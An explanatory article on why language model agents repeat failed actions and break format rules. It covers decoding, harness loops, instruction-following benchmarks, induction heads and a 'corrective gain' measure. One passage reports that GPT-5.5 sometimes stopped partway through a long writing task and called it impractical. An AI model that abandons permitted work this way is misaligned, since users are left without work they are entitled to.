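# Why language model agents repeat actions and break formats they were told to keep, and what narrower context and structured output change

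## How an agent picks its next action, and where instructions enter

A language model agent is a program in which a language model works on a task in steps. The model writes an action, such as a request to search a calendar or run a piece of code. Ordinary software carries out the action and adds the result to the text the model reads before writing its next action. Coding assistants such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code work this way.

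Developers usually give an agent written rules. Some forbid repeating an action, or at least retrying one that has just failed. Others require answers in a fixed format such as JSON, which uses named fields that software can read reliably. Agents break both kinds of rule. Repetition is common enough that agent frameworks include loop detectors and step limits to contain it, as Gumaan (2026) notes in *Feedback That Backfires*, a study of small models that repeat failed actions.

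### Tokens and the choice among them

Before a model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with its integer position in a fixed list called the vocabulary. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that in OpenAI's coding agent, the model receives text as a sequence of these integers and generates more of them one at a time, which software then converts back into text.

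At each position, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given all the preceding text, called the context. A separate procedure, the decoder, picks one token and adds it to the end of the context, and the model repeats the computation. An action of fifteen tokens takes fifteen such choices, each dependent on the earlier ones.

The decoder can pick each token greedily or by sampling. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same context yields the same action every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and raising a setting called temperature makes less probable tokens more likely to be drawn. Researchers like greedy decoding because it removes chance from a comparison, which is why Gumaan ran agents that way. Users of commercial models cannot always do the same. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release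 notes* (2026), a request to Claude Haiku 5.5 that sets the temperature can fail with an error. A result under greedy decoding may therefore not hold for an agent that samples.

### The loop

According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model only emits a structured request, and other software performs the operation. The operations an agent's model can request are called tools, and each has a name, a description and a set of arguments. The harness is the software around the model that assembles its input, executes its actions and selects what to record.

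One step of the loop goes like this. The harness sends the context to the model. The model writes an action. The harness executes it, then adds the action and its result to the end of the context and calls the model again. Gumaan writes this as an equation, in which the plus sign stands for adding text at the end:

context at step t+1 = context at step t + (action at t, result at t)

The transcript is the part of the context that grows this way. The harness normally copies every action into it word for word, including failed ones, which are followed by the error message.

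Bolin points out that Codex deliberately keeps the old input as an exact prefix of the new one so that the provider can reuse its earlier computation, which works only for unchanged text. With that reuse, the computation needed to run the model over a conversation grows in proportion to the conversation's length rather than to the square of its length. So when the user's working directory changes midway, Codex adds a new message and leaves the old one alone. Anthropic is stricter with Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026. If a harness edits an earlier message and then sends back a later block of the model's own reasoning, the request returns an error. A harness can still rewrite the record of a failed action, but it loses some of the reusable computation and, with Claude Fable 5.2, can't send back the reasoning that came after the edited message.

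Every model has a context window, which limits the total number of tokens in its input and output. When the transcript nears that limit, the harness replaces older parts with a summary. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* warns that the summary may not preserve specific instructions from early in the conversation.

The loop stops when the model writes a reply with no tool call. Anthropic's agent software sets no default cap on steps or spending, so an agent that keeps issuing the same failing call can go on until something outside the model stops it.

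### Where the instructions sit

Most standing instructions go into the system prompt, which the developer places before the user's request. Others arrive in tool descriptions, in project files that the harness loads at the start, or in the user's messages. Bolin lists four roles that label text for OpenAI's models and indicate how much weight each piece should have. From highest to lowest, they are system, developer, user, and assistant.

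Instructions of every rank end up as tokens in the same sequence. Training makes a model inclined to follow them, sometimes strongly, but the word "never" doesn't directly control the decoder. It only changes the probabilities of later tokens, as every other word in the context does. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes Claude Code's instruction files as "context, not enforced configuration" and doesn't guarantee strict compliance. It advises developers who need to block an action outright to write a hook, a script that the harness runs before a tool call and that can refuse the call whatever the model has written.

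### An office agent with two rules

Consider an agent that handles office chores with a handful of tools. It is a simplified relative of the agents in ToolShed, the simulated workspace with twelve tools that Gumaan built, though ToolShed's agents write Python-style calls where this one writes JSON. After one failed action, its context looks like this:

| Line | Kind of text | Content |
|---|---|---|
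| 1 | Rules | Never repeat a call that has failed. Answer only with a JSON tool call. |
| 2 | Tools | `find_contact` (name: exact full name), `send_message`, `list_events`, `read_file` |
| 3 | Task | Send Dana Bergmann the agenda for Thursday. |
| 4 | Action | `{"tool": "find_contact", "name": "Dana"}` |
| 5 | Result | Error: no contact named "Dana". |
| 6 | Action | (the model writes this next) |

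Line 2 requires an exact full name and line 3 contains one, so the agent's sensible next action is to repeat the call with "Dana Bergmann" in place of "Dana". Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes this kind of recovery as normal for the company's models, which make two or three attempts with corrections before apologizing to the user.

Two other continuations matter more here. The agent may write line 4 again, character for character. That breaks the first rule but keeps the second, since the output is a well-formed JSON tool call. Or it may write "I will look up Dana Bergmann's address now", which repeats nothing but breaks the second rule because it contains no tool call.

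### Shifting a probability and setting it to zero

The failed call and the corrected one are identical through the letters `"name": "Dana`. If the decoder picks a closing quotation mark next, the agent begins to repeat its mistake, whereas picking "Bergmann" (treated as a single token for simplicity) leads toward the correct call. The figures below are invented to illustrate how differently an instruction and a decoder rule affect this choice.

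| Situation | Closing quotation mark | "Bergmann" | Greedy decoding | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 0.55 | 0.40 | always takes the mark | takes the mark 55% of the time |
| Instruction with a weak effect | 0.50 | 0.45 | always takes the mark | 50% |
| Instruction with a stronger effect | 0.42 | 0.53 | never takes the mark | 42% |
| Decoder rule against the mark | 0 | 0.89 | never takes the mark | 0% |

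In the second row, the instruction moves the probabilities in the right direction, but the greedy agent's behavior doesn't change. In the third row, the greedy agent no longer goes wrong, while the sampling agent still does more than 40% of the time. A count of violations can therefore hide or exaggerate a real shift in the probabilities, depending on how the decoder picks.

Only in the last row is the unwanted token impossible to pick. Software sets its probability to zero before the decoder picks, then divides the remaining probabilities by their total (0.40 / 0.45 = 0.89). Doing this for every token that would break a formal rule is called constrained decoding. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* gives the example of a booking tool that expects a whole number of passengers. Claude might otherwise supply the word "two" or the digit in quotation marks, but with the constraint the output always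 contains the number 2.

Such a rule blocks only the tokens it forbids, though. At the point in question, the rules of JSON permit both the closing quotation mark and "Bergmann", so a decoder that enforces valid JSON would let the agent repeat its failed call for as long as the harness kept prompting it.

### Measuring a shift: log-probability and the nat

Counting violations is one way to find out what an instruction or a transcript does to a model. Another is to read the probabilities directly. The probability of a whole action is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier ones in place, and such products soon become too small to handle comfortably. Researchers therefore take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

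log p(action) = log p(token 1) + log p(token 2, given token 1) + log p(token 3, given tokens 1 and 2) + …

Log-probabilities that use natural logarithms are measured in nats. A rise of 1 nat multiplies a probability by about 2.72, so a token with a probability of 0.02 rises to about 0.054 and is still unlikely. Some authors instead use odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. For small probabilities, the odds grow by nearly the same factor, about 2.8 in this example.

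An action can gain many nats and still be unlikely. If each of the fifteen tokens in an action gains 1 nat, the action gains 15 nats and becomes about 3.3 million times as probable. If it started at one in a billion, its probability is now only about one in 300. Longer actions can also gain more nats because they have more tokens. To compare short tool calls with whole Python functions, Gumaan divides each change by the number of tokens.

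A researcher can also use the same probabilities to tell, without running the agent, whether it would repeat a given failed action under greedy decoding. It would if each token of that action ranks first at its position.

All this requires access to the probabilities. Anyone who can download a model's weights has this access, but customers of a commercial service may not. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user quotes an error message that reasoning models do not support log-probabilities, though the same user got some from GPT-5.1.

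### Rules about the output and rules about the past

The office agent's second rule is a format constraint, an instruction to write the output in a given form. Software can check it using only the current output. The test is the same at every step, and someone can write it before the agent starts.

Its first rule is a repetition constraint, an instruction to vary actions or not to repeat one. Whether an action breaks this rule depends on what happened earlier as well as on the action itself. The call in line 4 was allowed when the agent wrote it, but after line 5 the same call would break the rule. In symbols, the action at step t must not belong to F(t), the set of actions that have failed before step t, which grows as the agent works. Enforcing the rule requires a record of this set. The model's only record is the transcript, so if the harness summarises line 4 away, the agent may break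 the rule with no way of knowing it.

Repetition is also harder to define than format. If the agent puts the `name` field before the `tool` field, the text differs from line 4 but the call is the same. Gumaan counts repeats both ways, first character for character and then after sorting the arguments into a standard order. Some repeats are sensible. A call that failed because of a network fault may well succeed a minute later, and an agent that has just added a meeting has good reason to list the day's events again. This is presumably why the office agent's rule covers only failed calls, though even that is too strict when the failure was a network fault.

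Each kind of instruction can be a prohibition, which is an instruction to leave something out, or a requirement, which is an instruction to put something in. "Never repeat a call that has failed" is a prohibition. "Answer only with a JSON tool call" is mainly a requirement, though the word "only" also prohibits everything else. Real prompts mix the two. Gumaan's instruction against repetition starts with a prohibition and then adds a requirement to change the call before trying again. In the prompt for the Python tasks, the requirement to give one function definition and the prohibition on comments and explanations both concern format.

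A prohibition does not specify what the agent should do instead. After the error in line 5, the office agent could reply "Sorry, I could not find Dana" or call the wrong tool, and either would satisfy its first rule.

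## How often models break repetition and format instructions

A violation rate is hard to interpret without knowing how researchers counted violations. The same batch of answers can have a violation rate of 5% if they score each rule separately, or 40% if they count an answer as a violation when it breaks any rule.

### How researchers count violations

A program can check some rules, such as a paragraph limit, a forbidden word or valid JSON, and it gives the same result every time. A rule such as keeping a friendly tone is much harder to check with a program, so researchers often ask a second language model, called a judge, whether the answer follows it. Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) tried both methods on a writing benchmark in *When Instructions Multiply*. With five instructions per prompt, the program counted 57.4% of answers as following all five, while GPT-4o as judge counted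 81.5%. With ten instructions, the program counted 21.3% and the judge 65.7%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a newer judge may well do better, but benchmarks that rely on a judge probably overstate how often models follow instructions, and more so when the prompt contains many.

Then there is the choice between scoring instructions one by one and scoring them together. Take m answers with n instructions each, and let s(i, j) be 1 if answer i keeps instruction j and 0 if it doesn't:

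per-instruction rate = sum of all s(i, j) / (m × n)

all-instructions rate = share of answers i for which s(i, 1) × s(i, 2) × … × s(i, n) = 1

The all-instructions rate scores an answer as zero if it misses even one instruction. The names of these measures are easy to confuse, because Harada and colleagues call the all-instructions rate "prompt-level accuracy", while *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same name for the average share of constraints that an answer keeps.

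With agents, researchers can also count violations per step or per run, where a run is one attempt at a task from start to finish. An agent that breaks a rule at one of 50 steps has followed it 98% of the time, but the run still contains a violation. The count per run is what matters if that step deleted a file or sent a message.

### How small rates add up

If an agent follows each of ten instructions in 95% of its answers, and its failures are independent, it follows all ten in about 60% of its answers (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). The other 40% break at least one instruction.

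By the same arithmetic, an agent with a 2% violation rate per step has a 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64 chance of at least one violation in 50 steps. For 95% of such runs to have no violations, the rate would have to fall to about 0.1% per step.

Both calculations assume that the 95% or 98% rate stays the same regardless of other conditions, which is often false. Harada and colleagues tried to predict how often models would follow all ten instructions in a prompt by multiplying the success rates for each instruction given alone. The prediction was off by an average of 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they used each instruction's success rate from prompts that also contained the other nine, the error fell to 0.02. Multiplying therefore works if the rates come from prompts with as many instructions as the one being predicted. In a companion test on Python code, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to a maximum line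 length 97% of the time when that was its only style rule, and 2% of the time when it had five others.

Violations can also cluster. A rate of 2% per step could come from an agent that slips at random, or from one that makes no violations in 24 runs out of 25 and spends half of the remaining run stuck. In the second case, only 4% of runs contain a violation, rather than the 64% expected from random slips. Repetition is often closer to the second case, since an agent that has repeated a call once tends to keep repeating it.

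### Many instructions at once

IFEval, a 2023 benchmark of 541 prompts, made it common to test models on rules that a program can check, such as writing a blog post of at least 400 words. Purpura and colleagues count an average of 1.54 constraints per prompt, far fewer than a working agent has to follow.

*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) introduces IFScale, a benchmark that asks for a business report containing between 10 and 500 given words in their exact form. Each word counts as one instruction. Twenty models were run five times at each list length. With 500 words, the best model included 68% of them. Reasoning models such as o3 were nearly perfect up to 150 words or more and then declined, GPT-4.1 declined steadily, and GPT-4o declined early. At moderate lengths, models tended to miss words near the end of the list more often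 than words near the start. Most failures on long lists were omissions, but models sometimes used the wrong form of a word, such as "accountable" instead of "accountability".

Those numbers are out of date. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* reports that in a May 2026 rerun, the new models included every word on a 500-word list, so Arize, which sells monitoring software for agents, had to build a longer one. GPT-5.5 still included 99% of the words on a 5,000-word list, though its score dipped at 4,000. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half of the 5,000 words, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was already missing nearly half at 2,000. The rerun also found new kinds of failure. GPT-5.5 occasionally stopped partway and said the request was impractical, and Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its whole output allowance on reasoning and wrote little or no report.

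It would be a mistake to conclude that GPT-5.5 can follow 5,000 instructions. Even at 99%, about 50 words are missing, so the all-instructions rate is presumably close to zero. And including a word is about the easiest rule there is. When Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, mixed rules of 36 different types, the same GPT-5.5 kept all of them in fewer than half of its answers once there were seven. Claude Opus 4.7 fell below half at six, and 12 of the 15 models at three or fewer. Many of these rules are contrived (a sentence that correctly states its own word count, for instance), so "seven" is hardly a constant of nature. But a program checked every one, and the types make for a useful comparison:

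| Rule | Kept when it was the only rule | Kept on average, with 1 to 12 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Include a bullet list | 99% | 67% |
| Include a Markdown table | 94% | 64% |
| Write an exact number of paragraphs | 100% | 40% |
| Never use a given word | 98% | 90% |
| Never use the same pair of adjacent words twice | 51% | 52% |

Models follow the format rules easily when each is given alone, but less reliably when the rules are combined with other instructions. The last two rows are both prohibitions, yet models almost always avoid a forbidden word and avoid repeating a word pair only about half the time. This is probably partly because the forbidden word is in the prompt from the start, while the list of forbidden pairs grows with every word the model writes, much as an agent's list of failed calls grows. Ordinary English also repeats pairs like "of the" constantly, which makes the rule hard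 for anyone to follow.

Vasileva also looked for rules that interfere with each other and found few. Failures were nearly independent, except when two rules depended on the same feature of the text. For example, a wrong number of sentences breaks every rule that involves sentences. Purpura and colleagues gave five models up to 20 constraints of the sort a marketing department might write, and reported that some constraints help or hinder one another. The findings may differ because several of the rules Purpura and colleagues chose concern the same thing, such as the length and layout of paragraphs.

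Repeated attempts help less than they would if failures were independent, because a model that fails a prompt once tends to fail it again. Vasileva had three models answer each prompt five times and counted a success if any answer followed every rule. If the failures had been independent, Claude Opus 4.6's success rate should have risen by up to 54 percentage points, but it rose by 22 at most.

In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) tested plainer rules on five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model wrote short essays under 10 to 160 rules. Five rules were always included, among them a word-count range and a fixed closing sentence, and the rest required or banned particular words. Claude Sonnet 5 kept every rule in 94% of essays with 10 rules, 75% with 20 and 24% with 40. With 80 rules, only four of the 800 essays from all five models broke no rules. If failures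 were independent and each rule stayed equally likely to be kept, a model that kept ten rules 94% of the time would keep forty about 77% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 must therefore have followed each rule less reliably as the list grew, even though most of the added rules were easy.

The way Eliav wrote the rules down made little difference for most models. Moving them from the system prompt to the user's message had a larger effect, but its direction varied by model. With 160 rules, the move raised Claude Haiku 4.5's per-instruction rate by 6.6 percentage points and lowered Gemini 3.5 Flash's by 8.7.

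Rules differ so much between benchmarks that "seven rules" in one can't be compared with "forty rules" in another. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, proposes a common unit. The model copies out a meaningless text and replaces certain words according to a list, so every rule has the same form and every replacement is either right or wrong. Capacity is the number of rules at which the model still gets a chosen share of replacements right. Across 642,430 replacements, GPT-4o mini's capacity at 95% correct was about 37 to 38 rules, and half that when every word needed replacing. Kutomanov measured only GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, so the result shows that the method works but is weak evidence about current agents.

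### Instructions from real agents

*AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 707 instructions that pair user requests with system prompts from 50 working agents, including the coding assistant Cursor. The instructions average 1,723 words and 11.9 constraints. Code, GPT-4o or a mix of both checked whether models met each constraint. No model met every constraint in more than 27.2% of the instructions. OpenAI's o1-mini met the largest share of individual constraints, 59.8%. It met 66% of those about formatting, but only 43% of those about tools and 38% of those that apply only under some condition. GPT-4o met 58.5% of the constraints, compared with a score of 87.0% on IFEval, another instruction-following benchmark.

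These results also show that violations cluster in some instructions, presumably the long and difficult ones, while others have almost none. If o1-mini broke constraints independently, it would meet all the constraints in a twelve-constraint instruction about 0.2% of the time. Across the benchmark, it met all the constraints in 26.9% of instructions.

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers somewhat newer models than AgentIF, whose models all date from 2024 or early 2025. It has 1,645 dialogues, for which human experts wrote both the prompts and the criteria. An answer passes only if it meets every criterion, and there can be up to 20. GPT-5 passed 77.9% and Gemini 3 Pro 74.7%. The dialogues that test rules in the system prompt are the most relevant to agents. GPT-5 passed 72.8% of these, compared with 86.9% of those that test complex instructions in a single message. The system-prompt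 dialogues have more criteria and average eleven turns, and models tend to follow instructions less reliably as conversations get longer.

GPT-5's 77.9% may not match how often it obeys ordinary prompts, because He and colleagues kept only prompts that had already made a model fail, which lowers the scores, and used o3-mini as judge, which may raise them. Both benchmarks also score single answers. If an agent met every constraint in 78% of its answers, independently at each step, it would complete ten steps without a violation about 8% of the time.

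The newest models in these tests are Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which Eliav's July 2026 experiments included. None of the tests include Claude Fable 5.2, which came later.

### Repetition in agents

Repeating an action breaks an instruction only if the agent was told not to do it. Most studies of loops count how often agents loop, whether or not the prompt allowed repetition, so their figures don't measure how often agents break instructions.

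The most detailed figures come from *TIDE* (2026), a study of 17 models in five simulated environments. *TIDE* measures the loop ratio, which is the share of all actions that immediately repeat the cycle the agent has just completed. A cycle is a sequence of actions that returns the environment to an earlier state, or a single action that leaves it unchanged. If an agent takes four actions and walks into the same wall each time, the last three count as repeats, so its loop ratio is 75%.

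| Model | FrozenLake | Sudoku | WebShop | BlocksWorld | AlfWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 63.3% | 15.7% | 17.5% | 51.0% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 32.0% | 22.5% | 36.7% | 15.8% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 9.8% | 34.3% | 4.5% | 28.5% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 37.7% | 4.2% | 5.7% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.7% | 0.0% | 9.2% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
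| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In FrozenLake, a walk across a grid with holes in it, nearly a third of Qwen3-4B-Instruct's actions repeated a cycle it had just completed. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly ever repeated cycles in FrozenLake, BlocksWorld (a block-stacking puzzle), AlfWorld (household chores in text form), or WebShop (a mock online store).

*TIDE* concludes that larger models within a family consistently loop less, and most of its results support this. In FrozenLake, however, the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 looped more than the 4-billion one, and Llama's loop ratio rose from 5.4% to 9.5% between its 8-billion and 70-billion versions. Reasoning before each action reduced the small Qwen model's loops in FrozenLake and WebShop but increased them in the other three environments. A low loop ratio doesn't show that a model is competent, since Llama-3.1-8B,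 with its 5.4%, solved only 12% of the FrozenLake tasks.

The near-zero results come from strong 2025 models on fairly short, tidy tasks. It is unclear whether they would hold for the day-long coding jobs that people now give to agents.

Earlier benchmarks are less useful. AgentBench, which tested language models in eight environments in 2023, separated runs that ended in a badly formatted answer or an invalid action from runs that used up their permitted rounds. But an agent can run out of rounds by repeating itself or just by being slow, and AgentBench counts both cases together.

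For *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, Roig (2025) reviewed 900 transcripts by hand, from three models limited to 20 rounds per run. In one simple task, creating a directory with two files in it, IBM's Granite 4 Small succeeded in 29 of 30 runs. In the other run, it left the final brace off a JSON tool call. The harness returned an error that the call was not valid JSON, with an instruction to try again with better formatting. The model made 19 more attempts, some identical to the first and some with pointless changes to other characters. It left off the same brace even when it switched to a different tool. Only 3% of runs failed, but nearly every step of the failed run broke the format.

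Roig sampled at a temperature of 0.4, so greedy decoding did not cause the loop. In another task, Granite recovered from errors of this kind in two runs and failed to recover in six. It also got stuck in ways that a count of identical calls would miss. For example, it queried a database with one invented column name after another and never used the tool that lists the real ones.

Granite kept receiving a request for a better call, which is close to an instruction not to repeat the old one. Explicit bans on repetition are rarer in this research. Vasileva's rule about pairs of words is one, but it applies within a single answer. Gumaan explicitly told agents not to repeat failed calls, but only agents built on small models.

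## Why a recorded action is likely to be written again

When a tool call fails, the harness normally adds the call and its error message to the transcript. The error message gives the model a reason to try something else, but language models also tend to reuse text from their context, which now includes the failed call. In the small models that researchers have measured, this tendency to reuse text is much stronger than the effect of the error message.

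### How a model copies from its context

A language model processes text in layers, each containing many attention heads. At every position, an attention head assigns weights to the tokens up to that point and carries forward information from those with the largest weights. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a pair of heads that copies sequences. If token A appeared earlier with token B right after it, and A has just appeared again, the pair makes the model more likely to write B next.

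1. In one layer, a previous-token head adds to every position a trace of the token before it. The position of the earlier B therefore contains a trace of A.
2. In a later layer, an induction head at the new A gives a large weight to positions that contain a trace of A. That leads it to the earlier B, and it raises the probability that B comes next.

Once the decoder has written B, the same steps favor whatever followed B before, so the pair of heads can reproduce a long sequence. For example, after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", they favor "sat on the mat". This works for any tokens A and B. Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by showing a model a sequence of random tokens twice, because only copying can predict the second half.

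After its failed lookup, the office agent has begun a new call and written `{"tool": "find_contact", "name": "Dana`. The name "Dana" already appears three times in the context. In the task it is followed by "Bergmann", but in the failed call and the error message it is followed by a closing quotation mark. The failed call also matches the new one up to this point. Copying therefore supports both continuations, but it probably favors the closing quotation mark, which would repeat the failed lookup.

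Olsson and colleagues have strong evidence for this mechanism in small models, where they could switch heads off and see the effect. For large models, the evidence is mostly a correlation: induction heads form during the same short period early in training when models become much better at using earlier text. They also propose that some heads match more loosely, so that A and B only have to resemble the earlier tokens. If so, a recorded call could also make near copies of itself more likely.

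Developers can't simply remove these heads, because agents need them to copy text exactly, as when the office agent copies "Dana Bergmann" from the task. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (Doan, Hiraoka and Inui, 2025) reports a test in which Llama-3.1-8B saw ten labeled examples, then sorted short letter strings into those with a pattern, such as XHXH, and those without. Switching off one induction head had little effect, but switching off three or more, out of the model's 1,024 heads, cut the share of patterned strings it recognized by about 75 percentage points.

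### Each repetition makes the next more likely

Language models repeated themselves well before anyone built agents on them. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained a 750-million-parameter model on Wikipedia articles and used greedy decoding to continue a passage about a lunar crater. After one new sentence, the model wrote "The South Crater is located on the southern edge of the northern highlands" again and again. Only about 0.02% of sentences in its training text repeat the one before, so the model can't have learned this by imitating that text.

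Xu and colleagues fed the model a sentence repeated up to 100 times and recorded the probability of each token in each copy. With "I love oranges", for instance, they compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love". A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of tokens. Further copies raised the average probability until it leveled off. The same happened with sentences from books and Wikipedia, and with strings of random words.

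Sentences that were more probable to begin with gained probability faster and reached a higher level. This is a problem for an agent that uses greedy decoding, which tends to produce high-probability sentences. It also means a plausible mistake is more likely to turn into a loop than an improbable one.

Besides attention heads, Doan and colleagues looked for repetition neurons, which are units in the layers' feed-forward networks that become more active when a text starts repeating itself. Switching off those in the middle layers reduced repetitive output and only slightly impaired the model's ability to learn from examples. Switching off those in the last layers cut recognition of patterned strings by up to 60 points. Doan and colleagues suggest that induction heads detect a pattern and the neurons then enforce it. However, *Repetition Neurons* (2024) found that induction heads and repetition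 neurons peak in the same layers in Gemma-2B but not clearly in Pythia or LLaMA, so their roles may differ between models.

The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a theory of how copying can override other influences on the next token. In this theory, when induction heads contribute much more to the next-token scores than other heads do, nearly all the probability goes to the copied token. The other heads' contributions, presumably including the effect of an error message or an instruction, then barely change which token is chosen.

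### Loops that start for other reasons

Copying explains why loops continue better than it explains why they start. Two studies of reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, help explain why they start. Neither study involves tools, but an agent that reasons before acting could get stuck in the same ways.

In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), Pipis, Garg and colleagues gave open models problems from a high-school mathematics contest. They counted an answer as looping if the same sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. Under greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its answers, while QwQ-32B, the larger model whose outputs it was trained on, looped in 4%. The smaller model looped in 51% of its answers to hard problems and 13% of its answers to easy ones.

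A student that had learned its teacher's behavior perfectly would loop no more than the teacher. Pipis and colleagues therefore attribute much of the looping to errors in learning. They use small models trained to find paths through a graph to demonstrate two ways such errors can lead to looping.

One reason is that the correct step can be hard to learn. Suppose that in the training data the right next step has a probability of 0.7 and going back to the start has 0.3. If the model can't tell the right step from four others, the best it can do is split the 0.7 evenly among the five, giving each 0.14. Going back is easy to learn and keeps its 0.3. A greedy decoder will then go back every time, even though the model gives moving forward a total probability of 0.7. An agent that has just seen an error may be in a similar position. It could change the call in many ways, and if it can't tell which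 is right, repeating the old call can be the most probable single option even when the changes are more probable in total.

In the other demonstration, the right steps were all easy and equally good, but the trained model slightly preferred some of them, and the preference persisted. When the model returned to a junction, its top choice was the same as on the previous visit 80% of the time, and its second choice was the same 60% of the time. Copying the last decision can't explain the repeated second choice, because a greedy decoder never takes the second choice and so never adds it to the text as a step taken. The model came back to the same situation and computed nearly the same answer. An agent can likewise repeat a mistake because the task and tool descriptions that led to it are still in its context.

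Raising the temperature reduced looping in all these cases, but the models still put too little probability on the right step when that step was hard to learn, and they took many more steps than necessary.

The same researchers also found that models assign a higher probability to a repetition the longer it continues, and they reproduced this in the graph task. Including loops in one in a thousand training examples had no noticeable effect at the start of a path, but once the model had begun to loop, its probability of continuing rose toward 1.

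In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested models on 700 problems chosen to provoke loops, including long division to hundreds of digits and logical paradoxes. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B looped on 62% of them. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro looped on about 5% with reasoning turned on and 7% with it off, and never looped on either of two ordinary benchmarks. So even strong models of 2025 could get stuck, though mostly on this special type of problem and mostly by repeating digits.

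Models repeated ideas before they repeated whole sentences. In the model that Duan and colleagues examined most closely, a run of differently worded sentences with nearly the same content came before the exact repetition. These were often failed attempts at correction that began with "But" or "Wait". Counting identical text would miss this stage, as it would have missed the string of column names that Granite invented in Roig's transcripts. Once exact repetition began, the model's attention kept it going. Most attention went to the very first tokens and the latest 128 or so, and when the latest tokens are all repeats, little of the text the model attends to can support anything new.

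### Copying the form of earlier messages

A model can also copy the form of its earlier messages without copying their words, which can make it break a format instruction. Denis Domanskii, an engineer at the software company JetBrains, describes a case in the company's *When Tool-Calling Becomes an Addiction* (July 2025).

Domanskii was testing an agent built with Koog, the company's open-source framework, on a bug in a real software project. After about 100 messages of tool calls and results, the transcript had nearly filled the context window, so the harness prompted the model for the key facts about the project. The model produced another tool call instead. The harness stored that call as the summary. This left the agent with no useful record of its work, and it started the task over.

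Domanskii then sent the request with an empty list of tools, and the model called a tool that was no longer available. Moving the request into the system prompt didn't help either. One response included a summary, but inside a call to write a file named `summary.txt`.

The model wrote the summary once the whole conversation was joined into one string, with custom tags around each call and result, and sent as a single message. All the old calls were still in the context, word for word, but they no longer looked like a series of turns in which every reply had been a tool call. Domanskii concludes that the long run of calls had acted as a hundred examples of how to reply.

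This example covers one agent and one bug, and the article doesn't name the model. Training may also have contributed, since developers train agent models to follow a tool result with another call. The attempts are still informative, because moving the instruction and removing the tools both failed before changing the shape of the transcript worked.

Gumaan ran into a smaller version of the problem while preparing the tests described below. An early prompt included a short dialogue with a correct tool call, meant to teach the format. The models copied the speaker's label, "you:", into their replies, and the harness rejected those replies as malformed.

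The tendency can also help an agent follow a format rule. The office agent must answer only with JSON tool calls, and every valid call in its transcript is another example to follow. A malformed call is an example too, which may partly explain why Granite left off the same brace 20 times in one of Roig's runs.

### Corrective gain

In the sentence experiments of Xu and colleagues, nothing in the context indicated that repeating was wrong. An agent's transcript contains an error message after each failed call, and that could in principle outweigh the copying. Gumaan measures the balance with a quantity called corrective gain:

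corrective gain = log p(failed action, given the context before the attempt) − log p(failed action, given the context with the attempt and its error)

The gain is positive if the record made the failed action less likely, as the harness's designers intend, and negative if it made the action more likely.

To separate the effect of the call's text from that of the error, Gumaan replaces the error with a neutral message such as "Call recorded.", which says nothing about the outcome. The gain then splits into two parts:

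surface-form term = log p(failed action, given the attempt and a neutral message) − log p(failed action, given the context before the attempt)

meaning term = log p(failed action, given the attempt and its error) − log p(failed action, given the attempt and a neutral message)

Their sum is the negative of the corrective gain, because the neutral case cancels out. Another comparison replaces the error with a message that the same call succeeded. A model unaffected by the outcome would give that call the same probability after either message.

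For the office agent, the calculation might go as follows. The log-probabilities are invented and refer to the whole call with the name "Dana".

| Context | Log-probability of the call | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attempt | −2.0 | 0.14 |
| Attempt and "Call recorded." | −0.6 | 0.55 |
| Attempt and the real error | −0.8 | 0.45 |
| Attempt and a message of success | −0.5 | 0.61 |

The surface-form term is −0.6 − (−2.0) = 1.4 nats, and the meaning term is −0.8 − (−0.6) = −0.2 nats. The corrective gain is −2.0 − (−0.8) = −1.2 nats. In this example, the call is less likely after the error message than after either of the other messages, but the agent is still more than three times as likely to write the call as it was before trying it.

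### What Gumaan measured

Gumaan applied this to six models from four families, with between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters. The main tests used ToolShed, the simulated office. Each test item stopped an agent just before it made a call and measured the probability of a specific wrong call under each version of the transcript. The models didn't generate any text, so random sampling didn't affect the results.

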